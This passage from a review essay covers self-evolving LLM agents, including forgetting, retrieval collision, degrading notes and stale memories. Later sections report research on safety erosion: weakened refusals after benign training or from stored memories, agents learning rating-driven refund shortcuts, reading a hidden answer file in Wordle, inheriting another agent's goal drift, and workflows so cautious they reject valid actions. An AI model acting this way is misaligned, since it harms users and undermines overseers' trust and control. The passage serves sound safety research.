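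In the compound sequence, when the agent moved on to incomplete requests, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases into one, cutting them from 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end, the 4-point gain on the Formula 1 database had disappeared. But the agent kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained on the coding database, even though the share of the text about that database had fallen from 100% to 15%. Shortening the instructions doesn't always do much harm, and the effect probably depends on which details are kept.

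In the domain sequence, GEPA added new sections and kept all six sections about science experiments word for word. The text grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters, and the agent forgot nothing. But GEPA has no rule that requires it to keep old text, and doing so can make new tasks harder. After practice on the science experiments, the agent's accuracy on complete tool-use requests was 5.5 points lower than at the start.

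The compound sequence shows how such interference arises. After the two databases, GEPA's instructions required the agent to explore the data and test its queries before answering. When the agent later received incomplete requests, it looked things up instead of asking the user, and its accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start.

Chen and colleagues also tried the equivalent of replay, presenting the four kinds of task from the compound sequence in random order. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because all four kinds still had to share the space in one prompt. ReasoningBank's gain changed little, from 2.8 to 2.3, and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9.

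### Retrieval collision

ReasoningBank's retrieval by similarity worked well in the domain sequence, where tasks from different domains look very different. A task's closest match had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.95 within its own domain, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 in other domains. Once the agent had practised in a domain, it never retrieved lessons from other domains for tasks there, and it forgot nothing.

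Before the agent has practised a kind of task, its memory contains only lessons from other kinds. The software retrieves the most similar lesson even if it is barely related, so the agent received lessons about databases when it was handling incomplete tool-use requests. Its accuracy on those requests fell by up to 3.2 points. Requiring a minimum similarity could prevent some of these retrievals.

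No minimum similarity score would separate the incomplete requests from the complete ones, so a threshold low enough to admit the right lessons also admits the wrong ones. The two kinds of request involve the same tools and nearly identical wording but call for different behaviour. On average, an incomplete request had a similarity of 0.837 to its closest match among other incomplete requests and 0.840 to its closest match among complete ones.

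Chen and colleagues call this retrieval collision. At the end of the workflow sequence, the agent retrieved a lesson from a complete request in 52% of its attempts at incomplete ones. It made the opposite mistake in 46% of its attempts at complete requests. With 50 practice tasks of each kind in the memory, choosing lessons at random would do about as well. The agent's gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

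A wrong lesson doesn't always lead to a wrong action. At the end of the compound sequence, the collision rate was also 52%, but the gain on incomplete requests fell only from 5.0 points to 3.8.

Ranking lessons by past usefulness, as MemRL does, might not solve the problem, since each set of lessons is useful for its own kind of request. The software would need to check whether the request contains all the details the tool requires. This check takes some knowledge of the task, which a general measure of text similarity doesn't supply.

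### Forgetting in workflows, skills, weights and notes

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu and colleagues ran experiments on four things an agent can change. In each experiment, the agent adapted to one kind of task and then another, with or without a measure to protect what it had learned. The table gives its final accuracy on earlier tasks, in per cent.

| What the agent changed | Earlier tasks | Unprotected | Protected |
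|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, GPT-5.1 | Simple customer service | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Workflow, GPT-5 nano | Simple customer service | 46.8 | 55.7 |
| Skills, GPT-5 nano | Algebra | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Skills, GPT-4o mini | Algebra | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights, Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Weights, Llama 3.2 3B | Anatomy | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| Notes, average of two models | Mathematics | 81.6 | 83.3 |

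A workflow is the sequence of steps and prompts the agent follows. The researchers built one for simple requests to an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and had a language model rewrite it after failures on complex requests. The model kept adding checks. Each check might have prevented a particular failure, but together they made the agent too cautious. It rejected valid actions whose format was slightly unusual and gave up on conversations it could have rescued.

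The protected version reminded the model of the original workflow's goals, output rules and precautions whenever it made a change. This also raised GPT-5.1's success rate on the complex requests from 23.9% without protection to 33.4%, so protecting old abilities didn't prevent the agent from learning new ones.

Both figures were measured after the rewriting, so the gap between 41.8% and 52.8% shows the benefit of protection, not how much the agent forgot. There were also only 68 simple requests (14 for the airline, 30 for the shop and 24 for the telecoms company), and the net difference between the two versions was eight requests.

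In the skills experiment, the agent could store 30 skills and deleted the least-used ones when storage was full. It learned algebra, geometry and number theory in turn. Protection merged similar skills and made useful ones harder to delete. It improved results by less than two points on algebra and less than half a point on geometry. The gains were largest on number theory, at 2.4 and 2.6 points, but the agent had learned that subject last, so they aren't evidence of better retention.

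Yu and colleagues trained small models on their own correct answers to medical questions, with a penalty on weight changes similar to elastic weight consolidation. The penalty raised final accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points across three subjects and two models.

The notes experiment measured the loss directly. An agent wrote strategy notes while working on three areas of mathematics, then updated them while working on geometry. Its average accuracy on the three earlier areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the software protected notes that had repeatedly proved reliable, accuracy fell only to 83.3%, a loss of 0.7 points instead of 2.3. Each test had 200 questions, so the loss without protection was about four or five questions per test.

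The results all point in the same direction, but several of the effects are only about one point, so each of those might be due to chance. The workflow experiment has the largest effect but the fewest test tasks. Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that changes to an agent's stored text can make it forget, as changes to its weights can, but they only weakly indicate how much it forgets.

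### Notes that get worse with rewriting

An agent's notes can deteriorate even if its tasks never change. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without notes. The researchers then had it go through the same puzzles repeatedly. After each puzzle, it updated its notes and could consult the correct solution while doing so. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles.

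When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The damage therefore came from rewriting the notes after each puzzle, not from the solutions. Each rewrite could lose a detail or add a mistake, and the next rewrite built on the result.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. They had chosen puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which favours the no-memory figure but doesn't bias the comparison between the first and tenth rounds.

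Newer models had similar trouble when they worked as coding agents with full control over their own memory files. The table gives their percentage accuracy on ARC puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and later declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory. Chance alone is likely to cause some decline from the best of several scores, but probably not falls of 22 points.

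Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model merges lessons from problems that have little in common, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and draws rules from too narrow a range of examples. Replay is unlikely to help, because the agent already sees every puzzle in every round. The researchers recommend keeping the original records and rewriting less often. When agents could choose to keep, delete or summarise records, they mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

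### Facts that change

A note can also become wrong without being edited, for example when the delivery company changes its refund policy. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change with an agent that had to pick the right tool for each task. Partway through, they reversed the rule for which tool worked and did not tell the agent.

An agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, succeeded in 21% of tasks after the reversal, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. Replacing old records with the latest success didn't help either, because the agent kept following the outdated record and so had no new success to replace it with.

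The researchers' own method, TEPA, withdraws a record when the evidence turns against it. The software counts how many observations support a record (s) and how many conflict with it (f), and estimates the probability that it is still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with eight supporting observations and no conflicts has a q of 0.9, and it would take 21 conflicts to bring q below 0.3. To react faster, TEPA also withdraws a record whose recent success rate is below 34%, once it has at least three results. With this method, the agent succeeded in 95% of tasks after the reversal.

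A simple program made the choices in this simulation, so the 21% doesn't show how often a language model would rely on an outdated note. In a separate test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% with an append-only memory and 89.0% with either TEPA or a memory that kept only the latest version of each fact. Outdated facts hurt the language model's accuracy, but the test didn't include a version without memory, so it can't show whether a memory with outdated facts was worse than no memory.

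Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when an append-only memory does more harm than good:

ξ × η > b

Here ξ (xi) is the probability that the software retrieves an outdated record, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. If an outdated record appears in half of all tasks and the agent follows it 40% of the time, it causes errors in 20% of tasks. The agent would then do better with no memory unless the correct records raise the success rate by at least 20 percentage points.

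Withdrawing records can go wrong too. TEPA scored 4% on questions that required combining several facts, compared with 8% for the append-only memory. It scored zero on a very long stream of facts, compared with 35%. TEPA also has to detect when two records are about the same thing, which is easy for a customer's address and harder for a piece of general advice.

Correcting a fact may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. Suppose the agent noted that a customer was vegetarian, and therefore also noted that it should recommend a particular restaurant. If the customer starts eating meat again, someone may correct the first note and overlook the second. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports 90.7% accuracy when outdated conclusions stayed in memory after a correction, and 99.6% when they were removed. Replacing them with unrelated statements of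 the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text didn't cause the lower accuracy.

Agents also have to notice that something has changed. According to *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), one earlier benchmark gives the agent a description of each change. The paper's own benchmark, StaleWorld, alters databases without notice, and an agent that relies on an old procedure may modify the wrong records.

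### Large memories and unread notes

Removing outdated notes also keeps a memory small, which was a major concern in earlier systems. *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning* (Francis and Ram, 1993) discusses how knowledge learned to improve a system's performance can instead make that performance worse. One form of this problem is swamping, in which searching a growing store takes more time than the stored knowledge saves. Swamping had occurred in Prodigy, a program that learned rules for solving problems. Even massively parallel computers couldn't entirely prevent the slowdown, because choosing the best match takes longer as the store grows.

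Francis and Ram expected case-based systems to cope better with swamping than rule-based ones, because a good case can replace much problem-solving and the system can use it for many steps after a single search. They suggested remedies for swamping such as deleting some stored knowledge, limiting the search and learning less.

Search time is now a much smaller problem, and the scarce resource is space in the model's context. In a speed test by Zhou and colleagues, scanning an append-only memory after a million updates took about four thousandths of a second, and looking up a record by its key took less than a millionth. Language models usually take far longer than either to write a reply.

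Even a note that reaches the context may have no effect. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a user who mentioned three fish tanks over several conversations, one tank only in passing. When the user later asked how many tanks there were, the agent answered two, although its prompt contained all the conversations.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested whether agents store useful notes and then receive them when needed. Their benchmark has 25 kinds of ARC puzzle, each of which appears eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The agent gets one penalty point for every wrong answer and every example it requests, up to eight of each. An unsolved puzzle counts as 16 points. An agent that remembers a puzzle's rule can solve later versions without a penalty.

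After these 200 puzzles, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested it on new versions of the same puzzles. They measured

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U is the agent's average cost and U₀ is the cost for the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If the average cost falls from 8 points to 2, the agent has saved 75%. The table gives the results for two models.

| What the agent kept | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
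|---|---|---|
| The examples it had paid for | 37% | 44% |
| Notes of its own choosing | −1% | 25% |
| One checked program per puzzle, on instruction | 3% | 74% |

With both models, saving the examples worked better than using the agents' own notes. GLM-5.3 Flash had written a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the harness showed only six notes at a time and selected them without information about the next puzzle. Those six included the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions.

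The researchers also ran three different harnesses with GPT-6 Luna. None of the three saved a measurable amount with its standard instructions. One loaded its notes every time a puzzle returned, but the notes contained general advice, which had no effect on the cost. When the researchers told the agents to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it against the examples and save it for reuse, they saved 62% to 72%. Qwen3.5-9B couldn't do this by itself, but it saved 34% when GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the programs and both models had the instructions.

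None of the notes or programs measurably reduced the cost of solving puzzles the agents had never seen. Training Qwen3.5-9B's weights to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash cut costs by 29% on unseen puzzles and 57% on familiar ones. Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved fewer unseen puzzles with it than without it.

Every puzzle came with a label identifying its kind, so an agent could look up the right program without having to recognise the puzzle. Customers' requests have no such labels, so the agent could face the same retrieval collisions that Chen and colleagues found.

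AgentCL, another benchmark, covers work closer to an agent's usual tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it as controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks that test an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned from different tasks. Lenton and colleagues point out that AgentCL draws on a fixed pool of tasks. If a task returns unchanged, an agent that remembers the answer can appear to have learned a general skill.

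### What engineers can restore

Text takes much less storage than weights. GEPA's longest strategy in the domain sequence would fit in a file of about 8 kilobytes, whereas a copy of a model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An agent can therefore save every version of its instructions. TEPA also archives the records it withdraws and can restore them if later evidence supports them, for example when a shop returns to its summer opening hours.

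Engineers could compare two saved versions of GEPA's prompt and see that the rule about asking for missing details had disappeared. They could then restore it with the right condition and keep everything the agent had learned since.

This works only if somebody saves the earlier version and notices the loss. When GEPA condensed its seven sections about databases into one, the details it left out remained only in older copies of the prompt. The model hadn't learned those details in pretraining, so without an older copy the agent would have to learn them again.

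Pretrained knowledge is safer because notes don't change the weights. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles without notes but only half of them with its notes. The weights were the same both times, so the notes had masked an ability that was still there. With frozen weights, engineers can check for such masking by running the agent on the same tasks with its original prompt and an empty memory.

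## What happens to goals and safety training

An agent can keep all its abilities and still change what it tries to achieve or what it refuses to do. After pretraining, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware, and self-evolution can erode this training too. Researchers usually measure the effect by giving the agent a set of harmful requests and recording the share it declines (the refusal rate) and the share it carries out (the attack success rate). Attack success can rise because the agent has become more capable, so a fall in refusals is better evidence that it has become more willing to comply.

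### Four kinds of self-evolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their weights, memory, workflow or tools.

To test weight updates, the study compared published models before and after self-training. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks, solves them and learns from the results of running the code. SEAgent operates a computer and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. To test memory, the study used SE-Agent, a separate system, which worked on 50 software problems for three rounds, wrote down strategies and read them while handling new requests. To test workflow changes, it used AFlow, which spent 20 rounds revising the steps an agent follows to solve programming problems. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

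| What changed | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Safe replies to harmful requests | 64.0 | 59.5 |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Refusals to write malware | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5 | 55.3 |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malware | 99.4 | 54.4 |
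| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malware | 36.3 | 5.6 |

All four Absolute-Zero models became less safe on every test after self-training, but they were not very safe to begin with. Even the safest had given unsafe replies to 30% of one set of harmful requests. The change is clearer in SEAgent, which at first refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers but tried to do so after self-training.

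SE-Agent's model refused almost everything before it had a memory, but its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6% once it had one. The change in prompt may have contributed to this increase, because the first prompt was a single sentence, while the second was longer and also encouraged the agent to learn from past successes.

AFlow's final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and picked one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for malware, the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful.

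In one test of tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In another test, six models had to turn popular software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the projects. Neither test measured the agents before self-evolution, so the results show that agents check tools poorly but not whether self-evolution made them worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since adopted the memory and tool tests for a wider assessment of AI risks.

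### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. They suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it. If forgetting is the cause, a fine-tuned model would no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benign fine-tuning weakens refusal, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning, but began to plan the robbery after training on 1,600 general instructions and answers. A version trained on the same amount of school mathematics still refused.

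The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It worked as well as before on activity at the end of the request, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models therefore still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but the classifier doesn't show how they used it.

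Supervised training can partly explain why refusals weaken. Harmless examples nearly always begin by doing the task, so training on them makes such openings more probable, and whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its reply opens. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that all of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning on harmless web tasks, the model gave much higher probabilities to words that begin an action. The change in openings can't be the whole explanation, because solutions to mathematics problems also begin by doing the task, yet training on them weakened refusals in only one of Cao and colleagues' eight models.

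In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, Llama's success rate on harmless web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. Its completion rate on harmful tasks also rose, from 23.8% to 61.9%, while its refusals fell from 31.7% to 7.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's completion rate on harmful tasks rose from 14.3% to 57.1% even though its refusals also rose, from 3.2% to 12.7%, because it had become better at carrying out those tasks.

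These models learned from fixed examples, whereas *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tested self-training on three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. One of the two methods, based on GRPO, trained the models on mathematics problems they generated themselves. After 500 steps of this training, the share of harmful requests refused had fallen from 99.0% to 69.9% in Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% in Gemma 2 2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% in Llama 3.2 1B. On-policy training often preserves abilities, but it didn't prevent this decline in refusals.

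The researchers then identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, which made up less than 2% of the total. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. When a penalty kept these features close to their original values during self-training, all three models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and improved about as much at their tasks as without it. They may also have refused a considerable share of harmless requests, since the paper reports only that this share stayed below 18%. The paper also gives two different values for the penalty's strength, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

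A model can start refusing fewer requests without acquiring a hidden goal. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless records of tool use raised its rate of leaking information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. Separate tests found no scheming before or after training.

Restoring refusals by further training is difficult. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model additional safety training, which raised its share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the original 64.0%. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training on a different safety dataset lowered Qwen3-4B's score on multi-turn tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model learned to refuse or avoid calling tools.

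### How harmless memories weaken refusals

A frozen model can also become less safe, because the records it reads are mostly examples of completing tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents fill their memories while working on harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. They tested seven models with two memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. With Agent Workflow Memory, every model carried out more harmful tasks on all three benchmarks.

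To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents carried out in the ReasoningBank experiment.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
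| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. This also makes Shao and colleagues' result for SE-Agent more credible, even though their prompts differed.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memory supplied a procedure that was harmless in its original task, such as opening a container and putting something in it. In others, it only helped the agent format its actions correctly. Formatting accounted for 5% of GPT-4o's cases on the web and 39% of Claude's in a simulated household, so part of the increase in unsafe responses again comes from the agents becoming more capable.

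Real users also make harmful requests, and an agent may store what it did in response. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to the memory, GPT-4o carried out fewer harmful tasks but also succeeded at fewer harmless ones. Adding records of completed harmful tasks made it less safe. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), learning new skills increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21 combinations of agent and method, partly because one successful record can contain both a useful procedure and an unsafe step.

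### Records of rewarded shortcuts

Memory can change an agent's goal in practice without anyone editing the goal's text. Suppose the food-delivery agent stores each customer's rating. Refunds tend to earn five stars, while explanations of the policy earn two. When a new complaint arrives, the frozen model is given several past refunds marked as successes and is likely to issue another. The instruction to apply the refund policy hasn't changed, but the agent increasingly acts to get good ratings.

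Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, they wrote records of three successful and three failed past attempts, then gave the agent a new request. In one medical case, where the records favoured reassurance, the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, seven models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate. The researchers designed the records to favour the wrong choice, and the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test therefore shows that models can follow such a pattern, but it does not measure how often one would arise in ordinary work.

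The researchers also ran a live simulation in which Qwen2.5-72B handled customer requests for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. However, the test had only ten requests, and the rating instructions printed in the paper are for a different situation, in which only a salesperson who lies about a drone receives a high score. If the researchers used similar instructions for the refunds, the ratings rewarded bad service from the start.

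*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) offers cleaner evidence that shortcuts persist. Agents played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the full history of earlier games in context. A hidden file contained the answer. Three models sometimes found and read the file, usually after several games, and once a model had done so, it almost always did so again. Two other models never read it. The history included the agents' earlier use of the file and how to find it, so they may have repeated the shortcut partly because it had become easy.

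An agent can also pick up a changed goal from another agent's records. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure, but they often abandoned it when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already done so. A company that installs a better model but keeps the old model's memory could therefore pass the old model's changed goal on to the new one.

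Summarising can alter an agent's goals even when no reward is involved. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers scattered 20 project requirements through a long conversation, such as using Python 3.11 because the client hadn't upgraded. Some requirements disappeared after repeated summaries, and the model returned to common defaults without saying so. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which repeated rewriting turns a mild preference into a strong one. Outsiders who can influence what an agent stores may also plant false memories.

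### Finding and undoing a changed goal

If an agent starts to give refunds too freely, its engineers need to know what changed, when, and how to reverse it. They also want to catch the next such change before it affects customers. The table compares the two routes, weight updates and memory.

| Question | Goal changed through weights | Goal changed through stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the change? | No, only infer it from tests or internal activity | Yes if it is a written rule, less easily if many records imply it |
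| Can engineers find when it happened? | Only by testing saved copies of the model | Yes, if the system keeps a dated log |
| Can they restore the earlier version? | Yes, from a saved copy, but they lose later learning | Yes, and they can often remove one entry |
| Can they test it first? | Yes, before they release the new weights | Yes, but many agents use new text immediately |

Shao and colleagues' experiments show that some changes in an agent's behavior are easier to date than others. When they tested Absolute-Zero models every ten steps, safety declined gradually, and no single update accounted for the decline. In the customer-service simulation, they could use the logs to trace the change to one refund.

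*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that removing the evolved memory substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. But removing the whole memory also removes its useful lessons, and if an agent has learned from hundreds of records to prefer refunds, deleting a single entry won't remove that preference.

Weight updates are easier to test before they affect customers, because customers can't use a new model until engineers release it. With a memory like ReasoningBank's, a bad lesson can affect how the agent handles the next customer before anyone has read the lesson. A company could test new lessons before the agent uses them, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

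Reading a change to an agent's memory isn't enough to predict how the model will act on it. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models skills that were meant for harmless tasks and contained no harmful aims or unsafe instructions. On average, the skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, but they also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by 10.3 points. Skills written by experts had a similar effect. In one example, an agent refused to microwave a mobile phone when it had no skills, but with a general household skill it microwaved the phone despite recognising the danger.

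A reviewer could have approved every one of these skills, because the danger appeared only when the model combined a skill with a harmful request. Skills that matched the request led to unsafe actions in 53.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length. Retrieval that is better at finding matching skills can therefore make an agent less safe even as it makes the agent more useful.

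One model handled 50 requests safely without skills but unsafely with them. In 24 of these, it took an unsafe action but failed to achieve the harmful aim, so counting only completed attacks would have missed them.

### Proposed safeguards

Fang and colleagues propose three laws for self-evolving agents, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. **Endure:** the agent must stay safe and stable during any change.
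2. **Excel:** subject to the first law, it must preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks.
3. **Evolve:** subject to the first two, it must be able to improve itself as tasks, surroundings or resources change.

The laws are principles rather than a tested method, but their order implies that an update should be rejected if it weakens refusals, even if it raises task scores. GEPA and Meta-Harness select changes by task scores, which can't show whether refusals have weakened. Zhang and colleagues showed the risk by refining skills for 100 steps and choosing versions by their performance on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by another 9.6 points, but the rate of unsafe actions rose by 4.9 points, and every final set of skills was less safe than the one it started from.

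Validation before an update would therefore have to include harmful requests, as well as harmless ones to catch excessive refusals. It should also compare each version with the original agent, not just the previous version, because the change at each step can be too small to notice. Liu and colleagues' Qwen model lost 29 points over 500 steps, an average of about 0.06 points a step, which is less than one request on their 520-request test.

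Shao and colleagues recommend safety tests before each update, a permanent log of changes, saved versions that engineers can restore, and human review of any attempt to change fundamental goals, but they did not test these measures. The nearest evidence for protecting goal text comes from Yu and colleagues, whose agents kept more of their earlier ability when each workflow revision included the original goals, though that experiment did not measure safety. People reviewing goal changes would also miss the refund habit, because the agent's written goal never changes.

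Simple warnings have helped somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A safety instruction in AFlow's picking step reduced the attack success rate only from 83.1% to 77.5%. Telling agents to assess outside software for safety worked better, raising Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%.

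Hahm and colleagues tried controlling how the model's reply begins. Forcing Llama to start with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but cut its success on harmless tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model propose other openings and kept those that did best on both kinds of task. Across the models they tested, this greatly increased refusals with little loss of performance.

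In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the largest reduction in unsafe actions came from a separate guard that examined each proposed action and could block it before it took effect. The guard lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points across three benchmarks, and the agents still did better on harmless tasks than they had without skills. Such a guard can block an unsafe action whether the decision behind it came from the weights or from memory, but only if it detects that the action is unsafe. It could miss a single unjustified refund, which may look like an ordinary one.

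## Memory against training, and systems that use both

Many comparisons of memory with training use a different language model for each, so they can't show which method works better. Memento's lead over a trained agent, for example, came largely from its stronger models. More informative experiments give both methods the same model and tasks.

### Rewriting the prompt or training the weights

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, which rewrites prompts, with reinforcement learning by GRPO. Both started with Qwen3 8B and used the same six tasks. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task. The table gives the final scores in per cent.

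| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
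| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth as many attempts. GRPO trained only add-on weights, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching several documents. A short instruction, such as telling the model to search for whatever the first search missed, can help a lot on these tasks. Competition mathematics has no equally simple trick, and GRPO scored six points higher on it, although that test has only 30 problems.

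The two methods also received different feedback, since GEPA's model read comments on each attempt while GRPO had only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that richer criticism may improve a search whether it changes a prompt or weights. Some of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from its feedback rather than from leaving the weights unchanged.

### Learning from one task to the next

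Mirtaheri and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which both methods used the agent's own attempts and the same feedback. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 21 to 44 related tasks in each of four settings, such as a single code repository or database. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before the agent could learn from them, so the scores measure how much earlier tasks helped with later ones.

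The software used a simple memory, putting complete records of earlier attempts into the context without summarising them. The version with the best average kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space ran out. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five task orders.

| Method | Code repository | File management | Science measurements | Database | Average |
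|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Memory | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Memory and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Memory alone added 20.6 points and GRPO alone added 8.2. GRPO did about as well as memory only in the database setting, which also had the longest sequence of tasks. Short sequences favour memory because a single record can help with the next task, while reinforcement learning improves a model gradually. The results are therefore more relevant to an agent that is new to a job than to one that has already handled thousands of requests.

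Results also depended on the training method. The researchers tried self-distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or the feedback. Self-distillation alone lowered the average to 27.1%, below the score with no learning, and cut success at file management from 57.7% to 44.8%.

### Where training does better

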